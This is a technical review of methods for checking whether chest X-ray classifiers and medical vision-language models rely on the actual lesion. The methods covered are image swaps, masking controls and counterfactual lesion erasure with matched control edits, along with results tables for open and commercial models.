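Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for this by choosing the new X-ray according to its label. Their black boxes over marked findings were part of a larger audit, in which they asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of these questions, 1,852 asked whether a named finding was present. For 452 of them, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, and the answer was always "yes". The other 1,400 had 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers. The remaining 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contained a deliberate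 error.

Five of the systems were vision-language models. Two others were language models that served as controls and received only the question. The RAD-DINO classifier received only the film.

For each question about a finding, the team kept the wording and replaced the film twice, once with another patient's film that had the same label and once with one that had the opposite label. Let $C$ be the set of questions that a system answered correctly on the original film, $a_j$ its answer to question $j$ there, and $a_j^{\text{same}}$ and $a_j^{\text{opp}}$ its answers after the two swaps. Then

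$$K=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\mathbf{1}[a_j^{\text{same}}=a_j],\qquad F=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\mathbf{1}[a_j^{\text{opp}}\neq a_j],\qquad P=F-(1-K).$$

$K$, which the paper calls the unrelated-image answer rate, is the share of correct answers that the system kept when the label stayed the same. $F$, the opposite-label flip rate, is the share that changed when the label changed. $P$, the swap specificity premium, is the share that changed when they should have, minus the share that changed under the negative control.

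Gemma-4-26B kept 77.7% of its correct answers after a same-label swap, so it changed 22.3%, compared with 53.6% after an opposite-label swap. The difference is 31.3 points, but the published value of $P$ is 30.9 because Gemma sometimes gave no usable answer. $K$ covers 1,189 questions and $F$ covers 1,200, while $P$ uses only the 1,180 that Gemma answered under all three conditions.

Every answer LLaVA-Med-7B gave was "yes". It therefore kept 100% of its correct answers after a same-label swap and changed none after an opposite-label swap, so $P$ is $0-(1-1)=0$.

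All figures in the table are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50. It is calculated over the 1,976 questions that need the film.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | $P$ |
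|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

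(RAD-DINO can't read sentences, so its accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings, and its balanced accuracy only the 1,400 without a box.)

LLaVA-Med passes the negative control because no change to the film affects its answers. A negative control is therefore useful only alongside a change that should alter the answer. Mistral instead changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label changed, so its answers depended on the film but apparently not on the finding.

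Both results apply to the versions tested, a compressed Mistral and a converted LLaVA-Med. The team compared neither with its original. With a shorter wording of the question, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. Its few "no" answers came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number", in which "No." means "number".

The text-only MedGemma was more accurate than two of the systems that received the film. On the 452 questions with a marked finding, it scored 91.8%, and it scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma on the ones both models answered. It did well because it nearly always answered "yes", which was always correct for these questions. On questions that needed the film, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's. But on the sentences from reports, Gemma and Qwen had almost the same balanced accuracy as the text-only model, so they may have made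 little use of the film there.

Two radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding and half without, and were right on 86.0% and 82.0% of them. The eight systems were right on 50.0% to 73.0%. On a separate set of 80 films that all showed the finding, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

### What the swaps leave open

A same-label swap changes relevant factors as well as irrelevant ones. The new patient may have a fainter pneumonia, and a model that misses it will change its answer from "yes" to "no". Gemma's 22.3% therefore includes ordinary mistakes. $P$ equals the success rate on replacement films with the finding plus the success rate on those without it, minus 1, so it measures how well a system reads new films when the question gives no clue to the answer.

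A system can have a high $P$ while using the wrong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain and 10% of the others do, and that a model does not use the lungs but reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain. After a correct "yes", a same-label swap changes the answer in 20% of cases and an opposite-label swap in 90%. After a correct "no", the figures are 10% and 80%. $P$, the difference between the two rates, is 70 points either way, well above every system in the audit.

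Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge this, since they matched the replacement films only on the finding in question. To test the effect of view, they kept only the 680 questions for which all three films had the same view. $P$ then ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 for the four systems that used the film, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 before. Differences in view may explain some of the original effect, but the smaller set could also contain harder questions. They did not match the films on drains, pacemakers or other diseases.

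The team repeated the swaps with 1,380 questions on CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital, and got broadly the same results for every system. All eight systems tested were open, but the swaps require only a label for each film and the system's answers, so a tester could also run them on a closed product.

### Two places for the control box

Covering part of the film narrows down where the evidence is. If $M$ is the share of correct answers that changed when Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked finding, and $B$ is the share that changed when they moved the box elsewhere, the effect specific to the marked area is

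$$G = M - B .$$

The paper calls $M$ the causal grounding rate, $1-B$ the irrelevant-mask stability and $G$ the grounding specificity premium. For Gemma, $M$ was 29.8%. With the control box in the corner farthest from the finding, $B$ was 3.0%, so $M-B$ is 26.8 points, while the published $G$ is 27.0. With the box at the anatomically matched position, $B$ was 9.6%, so $M-B$ is 20.2 points, while the published $G$ is 19.8. The figures again differ because $G$ uses only the films Gemma answered under every condition. For LLaVA-Med, $M$, $B$ and $G$ are all zero.

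The matched box gives a smaller $G$ because it changes more answers by itself. A corner of a chest X-ray often shows little but a shoulder or empty background, so a box there hardly disturbs the reading. The matched box usually lies over the opposite lung. When the mirrored position would have overlapped the marked area, the team shifted the box along the same side of the image, and when neither position was possible they used the corner. The last column shows the range for the three vision-language models that used the film:

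| Position of the matched box | X-rays | Correct answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored to the other side | 322 | 11.2–18.9 |
| Shifted along the same side | 119 | 2.8–5.5 |
| Corner | 11 | 27.3–30.0 |

The control went wrong in the 11 corner cases because the marked areas were so large that the corner box covered up to a quarter of the finding. The other two rows suggest that covering some part of the chest isn't enough to change many answers, and that the mirrored position matters more. But those rows come from different films, and shifted boxes tend to be used for findings near the midline, such as an enlarged heart, which may be harder to hide.

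### Why the classifier barely reacts to the box

RAD-DINO had the highest $P$ of the eight systems, 41.8 points, but covering the marked finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. After subtracting the rate of changed answers under the control box, $G$ was 5.3 points with the control box in the corner and 3.5 with it in the matched position. These results are compatible because a swap replaces the whole film, while a box hides one part of it.

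The classifier decides from a single list of 768 numbers that summarises the film. If signs of illness are spread over the film, hiding one area may barely change the list. Those signs could be legitimate, such as disease in both lungs, or they could be tubes and the look of a film taken on a portable scanner. The answer may also stay the same because the classifier's scores are far from the cut-off.

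The classifier had trained on about 1,500 of the 1,852 replacement films in each swap, which may partly explain the high $P$ but probably isn't the main reason. On the 1,400 questions without a box, its balanced accuracy was lower for original films it had trained on (61.9%) than for the rest (66.9%).

Enlarged hearts are the most striking case, because their boxes were all accurate. Covering the heart changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1.0% of RAD-DINO's. The classifier may have used other signs of heart disease, or the box may have revealed the answer, since it was as wide as the enlarged heart it covered.

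### Whether the opposite lung is irrelevant

The matched box is a fair control only if the opposite lung is irrelevant to the answer, and often it isn't. Radiologists compare the two lungs because a faint shadow is easier to recognise when the other side is clear. Covering the healthy lung removes that comparison, so a change in the model's answer may be reasonable.

Pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs, is a worse case because it often affects both sides. The matched box changed between 33.3% and 57.6% of the three vision-language models' correct answers about edema, more than for any other finding with enough cases to judge. The corner box changed 11.9% to 27.3%, so the models' answers about edema were also easier to disturb in general. There were at most 43 edema films, and almost none of their boxes accurately marked the fluid.

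One radiologist read the 100 films with marked findings under every condition. The corner box changed about 4 of the reader's 86 correct answers, and the matched box changed about 8. This is weak evidence that the matched area contains something useful, since a person may answer differently on a second reading anyway. Under the matched box, the three vision-language models kept 89.2% to 90.4% of their correct answers on these films, almost the same as the reader's 90.7%, so it is not unusual for a model to change 10% of its answers under this control.

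A control box in the corner of the image probably disturbs the model less than a box over the lesion would, so subtracting its effect leaves $G$ too high. A control box over the opposite lung may hide real evidence, so subtracting its effect makes $G$ too low. If both assumptions hold, the effect specific to the marked areas is between 19.8 and 27.0 points for Gemma and between 4.0 and 7.7 points for Qwen.

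A better control would be an area of the same film that a radiologist marks as irrelevant to the question before anyone runs the model. For a nodule in one lung, this could be a clear part of the same lung, which leaves the other lung uncovered for comparison. For edema, the lungs may have no such area. The tester can then either place the box over the shoulder or upper abdomen, accepting that it covers a different kind of tissue, or drop the boxes for that finding and rely on swaps.

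## Erasing the lesion and comparing it with a matched edit

Painting healthy tissue over a finding, instead of covering it with a box, produces a counterfactual image, which estimates how the same patient's scan would have looked without the finding. Testers use it in place of $x_0$, the lesion-free film they normally can't get. The estimate fails if the editor leaves part of the finding in place or changes anything else.

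### Telling an editor what to change and what to keep

The simplest editor is an inpainting network, which changes only the area inside a mask. Diffusion models offer more control. They learn to produce images by removing random noise in many small steps. To edit a chest X-ray, the model adds noise to it and then removes the noise, guided by a text prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal X-ray.

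Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, controlled this process with two masks. (Xiong and colleagues later used the same editor to choose their test cases.) The edit mask marks what should change, and the keep mask marks what must stay. At each step the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{free}} + w\, m_{\text{edit}}\odot(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{free}}).$$

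The weight $w$ is 15, so the prompt acts strongly inside the edit mask and not at all outside it. After each step, the method copies the original film back into the keep mask. Areas in neither mask can shift a little, which lets the edited part blend into its surroundings. The masks act on a compressed version of the film, so fine detail may still change slightly everywhere when the model converts the result back into pixels.

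With this editor, the team could create a kind of patient that is rare in the data. Only 1% of the films in CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, show a chest drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set had just 16 of them. The team put the pneumothorax in the edit mask and the drain in the keep mask, and obtained more than 600 such films. In a similar way, they erased the marked signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 films and kept everything outside the marked boxes, including the side letters. The correct answer for every edited film is "no". These are the percentages that each classifier got right:

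| Classifier | Ordinary test films | Edited films |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the air and the drain | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| COVID-19, sick and healthy films from different sources | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, all films from one source | 74.4 | 76.0 |

The classifier trained on CANDID-PTX still reported a pneumothorax on about 82% of the films after the editor had removed it. Remnants of the trapped air probably don't explain this, because the classifier that had learned to outline the air should then have reported a pneumothorax about as often, and it did so on only 18%. This comparison is a useful check on the editing, although the two classifiers may react differently to the same artefact. A classifier that never reports a pneumothorax would also score well on the edited films, so these figures mean little without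 those for ordinary films. All four classifiers predate 2025 and are outdated.

### Editors that change more than the tester asked

An image editor trained on hospital films can learn the same misleading links as a classifier. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed a pneumothorax with LANCE, an earlier method that uses a prompt but no mask, the chest drain disappeared too. When they removed signs of COVID-19, the side letter vanished and the field of view changed. If a classifier relied only on drains, its score would fall on the edited pneumothorax image, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the lung.

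Editing without masks can also move the anatomy. The team added fluid to healthy lungs and had a network outline the lungs in the edited films. The overlap between the network's outlines and the original ones (the Dice score) was 0.955 on the unedited films, 0.939 after editing with RadEdit, and 0.801 after editing with the better of two versions of LANCE.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, had the opposite aim of changing a marker and keeping the disease. A classifier that recognises the marker, for example a pacemaker, guides their diffusion model towards an image with or without it. Halfway through the process, the method begins to compare the emerging image with the original, automatically masks the largest differences, and restores everything else. But if the editor makes a large change to the disease, the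 mask will include that change and it will stay in the image. Weng and colleagues warned of this and trained the guiding classifier only on sick patients, so that it couldn't learn to treat the disease as part of the marker.

To check the test, they trained diagnosis networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the sick patients had the marker. At 50%, the marker carried no information about the disease. These networks are positive controls that use real markers instead of planted squares. The table gives the average fall in score after removal and the average rise after addition. The last column gives the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

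| Marker and diagnosis | Sick patients with marker | Removal | Addition | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, skin cancer | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
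| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The test ranks the networks correctly, but its size-of-change measure doesn't fall to zero when it should. The score from the network trained on balanced pacemaker data still changed by 0.12 on a typical film, rising on some films and falling on others. The editing itself probably caused some of that change.

Edits meant to remove drains lowered the score by only 0.04, even for the network trained on data in which every sick patient had a drain. The drop may be small because the editing worked poorly. The edits changed the guiding classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains, so many drains were probably still visible afterwards.

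### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, added findings instead of removing them. Their editor takes a normal chest X-ray and a short prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and uses no mask. Two readers, a radiologist and a radiology resident, assessed 800 edited films between them. They judged 93% realistic, and for six of the eight findings they saw the requested abnormality in 89% to 99% of cases. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from later experiments.

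Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal films and ran four existing models that each score many diseases. In all four, adding one finding also raised scores for others. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile ranks. They conclude that the models use any sign of illness as a shortcut for every disease.

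That may be true, but another explanation is that the editor added findings nobody had requested. When it was prompted for fluid in the lungs, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films, compared with 35% to 50% for the other prompts. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on the lung-fluid films was often right. This doesn't explain every change so easily, since a lung mass also raised scores for hernia, and the readers seldom saw unrequested findings that were medically unrelated to the prompt.

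The test also compared edited films with untouched ones, so any response to the editing itself counts as a response to the disease. Running the same normal films through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would have measured the effect of editing alone. Percentile ranks are another problem because when most scores are close to zero, a tiny rise in probability can move a film past many others.

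Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real and edited films together. On NIH films, its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for a similar model trained only on real films. But because each edited film had exactly one added finding, the model also began to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### An erasure with its own control

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, added the missing control to the test. They collected 507 cases from public sets of colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT images. An expert had outlined a lesion in 219 of them, and the other 288 had none. The team left out lesions that were very small, diffuse, or larger than a fifth of the image.

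LaMa, an inpainting network, made two edits for each lesion. The first erased the lesion by filling the area inside its outline, widened by 5 pixels. The second, the matched control, filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. A model then answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?", about the original, both edited versions and unedited lesion-free images. It could also decline to decide or ask for a better image.

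Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as denied when the model answers that it is absent or declines to decide. The evidence sensitivity gap is

$$\text{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit}).$$

These invented models show how it behaves:

| Model | Denied after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every visible lesion and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 1 |
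| Always answers "present" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always answers "absent" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Misses half of the visible lesions | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reports half of the erased lesions | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

Without the control edit, a model that only detects editing would look perfect. The models in the last two rows have the same gap, but one is dangerous because it misses disease and the other because it reports disease that isn't there. Results should therefore include both the gap and the share of visible lesions that the model finds.

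### Nine commercial models

Between late October and late November 2026, the team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through their public interfaces, running each once on the main test. "Visible lesions found" combines the original and control-edited images. The next two columns show how often each model reported a finding on images where the lesion had been erased or had never been there. All columns except the last are percentages.

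| Model | Visible lesions found | Erased lesions reported | Lesion-free images with a finding reported | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9 | 51.6 | 26.7 | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
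| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |

All nine models found between 83% and 89% of the visible lesions, so a test on unaltered images would have shown little difference between them. But they also reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. GPT-6.1 Sol found the highest share of visible lesions and had one of the lower gaps. Warning the models in the prompt that the question might name an absent finding didn't solve the problem. On 150 cases, three of the models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) still reported at least 36.8% of erased lesions under that prompt and every other setting the team tried.

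The gap depended heavily on the kind of image. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 0.69 on colonoscopy images and 0.20 on chest X-rays. Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of −0.05 on chest X-rays, meaning it denied lesions slightly more often when they were visible than when they were erased. The chest X-ray group had only 41 lesions, so its exact values are uncertain.

The wording of the question alone can't explain the reports. When the team replaced the images in 183 lesion cases with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding, and each responded with a request for a better image. On images from the same cases with the lesion erased, the models reported between 42.1% and 56.8% of the lesions. A blank image is therefore an easy test for these models, because they can detect that it is blank, and it doesn't reveal a tendency to report a polyp whenever the picture shows a bowel. Lotfinia and colleagues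 got more answers without useful images, but they used different models and a different kind of question.

Some of the reports of erased lesions may have been correct, because 105 of the 219 questions were generic, such as "Is there an abnormality?", and "yes" is the right answer if the patient has a second abnormality. The models reported 44.8% to 70.5% of erased lesions on the generic questions and 37.7% to 53.5% on the 114 questions that named the finding. The difference was clearest in colonoscopy, where the nine models on average reported 52.4% of erased polyps after a generic question and 26.9% after a question about a polyp. The two kinds of question came with different images, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The figures for the questions that named the finding are still a fairer measure of persistence than the overall range of 41% to 62%.

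The lesion-free images are a poor baseline for these rates. Those taken during colonoscopies show normal landmarks, such as the start of the large bowel, while the polyps came from other places. At least seven of the nine models reported a finding on 26 of the 288 lesion-free images, which suggests that a few did contain a lesion. The ESG avoids both problems because it compares two edits of the same image.

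### Whether the lesion was really gone

The most serious objection is that LaMa may have left enough of the lesion for a model to recognise. Gurram and colleagues asked a gastroenterologist and a radiologist to read 212 images without telling them which were edited. They counted the gastroenterologist's answers for colonoscopy images and the radiologist's for all the others.

The specialists said that the finding was still present in 16 of 36 erasures made with LaMa and 17 of 36 made with Stable Diffusion, another editor. The team had decided in advance to accept a tool only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for this proportion was 10% or less, which in practice required no reports of a finding in 36 images. Both tools missed this threshold by a wide margin. The specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images, so some of the 16 reports for LaMa may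 have been false positives.

The nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The specialist had answered "cannot tell" for 5 of those 20 and a clear "no" for the other 15. The models reported the finding 37.8% of the time on those 15, and 64.6% of the time on the 16 rejected erasures.

These numbers partly support the objection. Slightly more than half of the models' reports on the 36 erasures were on images where a specialist also reported the finding. But incomplete erasure doesn't account for the rest, unless the models detected traces that a specialist missed.

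The evidence is still thin. The results are interim and come from one specialist for each kind of image, and the gastroenterologist is also an author. The team wrote the rule for analyzing accepted erasures after the radiologist had finished, though before running the analysis. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, there were only 10 erasures where neither reader reported the finding. The models reported it on those 26% of the time, with an interval of 10% to 42%, which missed the team's threshold because the lower limit had to be above 20%. More radiologists are reading the images, and the round stays open until two have finished or until 10 January 2027.

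Even a perfect erasure of the outlined area can leave evidence of the lesion elsewhere in the image, such as the mass effect of a brain tumour or the shadow that a solid breast lump can cast on ultrasound. A model that answers "yes" because of such a sign is still using medical evidence, although the lesion is gone. The experiment didn't identify what prompted the remaining reports, which could also have come from the organ, an instrument in view or the edit.

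Erasure works badly for findings without a clear edge. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) alter the image region corresponding to each phrase of a model's answer and ask the model again. They note that true statements about diffuse or absent findings may hardly change.

### Whether a model responds to the edit

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on images edited in the same way. The resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported 9.6% of the erased lesions in the main test and 84.9% of the visible ones. Its ESG was 0.758, compared with 0.470 for the best commercial model. It reported one lesion across the 20 erasures that the specialists had accepted.

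A model trained on edited images may simply learn to recognise the edits. LaMa does leave traces, since a network trained to detect them could tell control-edited images from untouched ones with an AUC of 0.826. A model that denied lesions after any edit would also deny them after control edits, but MedScope-4B denied 14.6% of lesions after control edits and 90.4% after erasures.

A more specific trick would escape the control. Erasures are always where a lesion was, and control edits are always somewhere else. A model could therefore learn to answer "absent" when it detects an edit in a place where lesions usually occur. To test this, the team edited the area around lesions without removing them. They used 143 lesions from a separate set of images and a version of the model from the first of its three training stages:

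| Edit with LaMa | Lesions denied (%) |
|---|---|
| Area of the same shape, elsewhere | 4.2 |
| Ring around the untouched lesion | 7.7 |
| Lesion erased, then its pixels pasted back | 7.0 |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6 |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7 |

The model rarely denied an intact lesion, even when the edit was right beside it. It still reported most half-erased lesions, which is reasonable because part of the polyp was still visible. This is good evidence that the model responded mainly to the removal of the lesion. But with TELEA, an older filling method that the model hadn't trained on, it denied 20.3% of lesions when a ring around the lesion was edited and 12.6% when the edit was elsewhere. That difference met the criterion the team had set in advance for concluding that the edit's location mattered. The original Qwen model showed a similar difference, so training may not have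 caused it, but there are too few data to be sure.

Control edits also helped in training. After first-stage training on erasures alone, a model had partly learned to treat any edited image as having no lesion. When TELEA had altered another part of the image, the model wrongly reported 43.2% of 125 intact lesions as absent. Adding control edits to the training images reduced this to 16.0%.

### Unedited pairs from the same patient

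Doctors work with unedited images, so the team looked for a test that uses them. A colonoscopy video shows the same bowel with and without a polyp in view. The team took 103 pairs of frames from REAL-Colon, a collection of such videos. Each pair has one frame with a polyp and one from at least 10 seconds away without a marked polyp. The natural ESG is the share of frames without a marked polyp that the model classifies as polyp-free, minus the share of frames with a polyp that it classifies as polyp-free.

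MedScope-4B had a large lead on edited images but no advantage on ordinary ones. Its natural ESG was 0.243, the same as the Qwen model's before training, compared with 0.466 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.447 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.320 for GPT-6 Astra.

The team then designed a variant, MedScope-4B-N, whose training also included unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays. They tested it on 116 pairs from LDPolypVideo, a collection from a hospital that had supplied no training images:

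| Model | Polyps found (%) | Polyp-free frames denied (%) | Natural ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 45.7 | 96.6 | 0.422 |
| MedScope-4B-N | 62.1 | 99.1 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 81.0 | 0.526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 83.6 | 0.466 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.2 | 75.0 | 0.302 |

MedScope-4B-N did better than MedScope-4B, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. The improvement also brought more false reports. On 316 new cases from other datasets, MedScope-4B-N reported 22.0% of the lesions that had been erased, compared with 8.3% for MedScope-4B.

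The two frames in an unedited pair differ in more than the polyp. The camera may be closer, the light brighter or the bowel cleaner when a doctor is examining something, and a model could learn those signs instead. Some frames labelled polyp-free may also contain a polyp, since REAL-Colon marks only the polyps that doctors removed. Erasure keeps the surroundings fixed but introduces an edit, so the two tests have different weaknesses, and a model that relies on the lesion should do well on both.

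### Learning the format of a test

Gurram and colleagues trained models with and without each kind of training image to see what it contributed. The first two figures for edited images are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Extra training images | ESG, edited images | Natural ESG, REAL-Colon pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.279 | 0.214 |
| Edited | 0.741 | 0.223 |
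| Unedited colonoscopy frames | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

Each kind of training raised the score on the matching test but barely changed the score on the other. The added frames came only from colonoscopy, so it is unsurprising that they barely helped on the edited test, which covers five kinds of image. But the edited training images included colonoscopies and still didn't help on ordinary colonoscopy frames.

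The two parts of the natural ESG show why. Without unedited frames in training, adding edited images raised the share of polyp-free frames in which the model correctly reported no polyp from 68.9% to 86.4%, but lowered the share of polyps it found from 52.4% to 35.9%. The model had become less likely to report a polyp, whether or not one was present. Gurram and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that an image with the lesion erased makes a model less likely to guess from the surroundings but gives it no new example of a lesion to learn from.

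The results for pneumothorax show that a good overall score can be misleading. MedScope-4B's first training stage contained only four images with a pneumothorax, and 80% of the training questions that mentioned one had the answer "absent". On 100 new patients with a pneumothorax, the model answered "absent" every time. It also answered "absent" whenever the pneumothorax had been erased, so it would have scored perfectly if only false reports were counted. After the team added films of 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to the training, a new version detected 53 of the 100.

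MedScope-4B learned to tell whether someone had filled in a lesion, and that skill didn't carry over to finding polyps in ordinary frames. The ring and paste-back experiments show that it didn't pass the edited test by detecting edits alone. A high ESG is therefore stronger evidence for a model that has never trained on such edited images. The tester usually can't find out whether a closed product has trained on them, and the scripts for rebuilding these test images are now public. An unfamiliar editing tool makes the test harder to learn in advance, but MedScope-4B still scored 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, which it had not trained on, so the tester also needs unedited pairs.

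## From test results to a conclusion about one model

MedScope-4B is a reminder that a good test result doesn't by itself show how a model will behave with patients. Suppose that a tester erases the trapped air from X-rays of a pneumothorax and a classifier's score falls. The tester can conclude that the classifier relies on the air only if four premises hold:

1. The edit removed the air.
2. The edit changed no other finding, organ or device.
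3. The classifier responds to edited films as it would to real ones.
4. The films represent those the classifier will meet in use.

Each premise needs its own check:

| Premise | Check | Likely mistake if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The air is gone | Specialists read edited and unedited films without knowing which are which | The classifier seems to ignore air that is still visible |
| Nothing else changed | Specialists look for other findings and devices that appeared or vanished | The tester blames the air for the effect of a lost drain |
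| The response is normal | Matched control edits, a second editing tool, unedited pairs | The tester mistakes a reaction to the edit for reliance on the air |
| The films are representative | Consecutive patients from the clinic, results by subgroup, a count of excluded films | The conclusion holds only for the selected films |

If the score falls, an incomplete erasure matters little to the argument, because the tester has probably just underestimated how much the classifier relies on the air. If the score stays the same, the first premise is critical, because the classifier may still be responding to leftover air. The second and third premises matter most when the score falls, because if either is false, something else could have caused the fall.

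To check the second premise, we need to know how the findings are connected. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) suggests drawing a diagram of what causes what before testing. For a pneumothorax, the diagram would show that trapped air can push the heart to one side and can lead a doctor to insert a drain. If a test erases the air but leaves the heart displaced, the X-ray still contains real evidence of the pneumothorax.

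The fourth premise can fail when the tester throws away bad edits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a similar problem in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). If a product rejects many images as "low quality", it may be rejecting the difficult cases and so look more accurate than it is. The draft recommends recalculating the results as if the product had failed on every rejected case. A tester can do the same with films that the editing tool spoiled.

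### An audit of an invented classifier

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 250 X-rays, each from a different patient and each showing both trapped air and a chest drain. The classifier gives every X-ray a score of at least 0.5, which counts as a "yes".

Before running the test, the auditor writes down what should happen. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) proposes templates for this, such as "rotating *p*% of the image's patches leaves *q*% of the labels unchanged", where the tester fills in both numbers. Here the auditor predicts that erasing the air will change most answers and that removing the drain will change at most 5% of them.

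An editing tool then makes four new versions of each film. One has healthy lung in place of the air, one has no drain, and one has neither air nor drain. For the matched edits, the tool fills two areas of the same shapes elsewhere in the chest. The auditor discards 50 patients' films because the tool left visible air or smeared the ribs. These are the results for the other 200:

| Version of the film | Average score | Average fall | Answers changed to "no", of 200 |
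|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | | |
| Matched edits | 0.92 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Air erased | 0.90 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Drain removed | 0.91 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Air erased and drain removed | 0.14 | 0.79 | 186 |

The last row shows that the score falls when both the air and the drain are removed, so the classifier relies heavily on the two together. Either one is enough for a "yes", so the score stays up when only one is removed. From the two separate removals alone, the auditor would wrongly report that the classifier uses neither. The matched edits also filled two areas but barely changed the score, so the amount of editing doesn't explain the fall.

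The auditor still has to check the premises. A radiologist reads 60 of the films with the air erased, mixed with 60 films from healthy people, and reports a pneumothorax on 2 of the erased films and 1 of the healthy ones. This supports the first premise. For the third, the auditor looks for unedited films that resemble the edited ones. The model's average score is 0.88 for patients whose lungs have re-expanded but who still have a drain, 0.89 for untreated patients, and 0.11 for patients with neither air nor drain. These are close to the scores for the corresponding edited films.

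The unedited films also show that, in practice, the classifier detects a pneumothorax in most untreated patients but keeps reporting one after treatment has worked.

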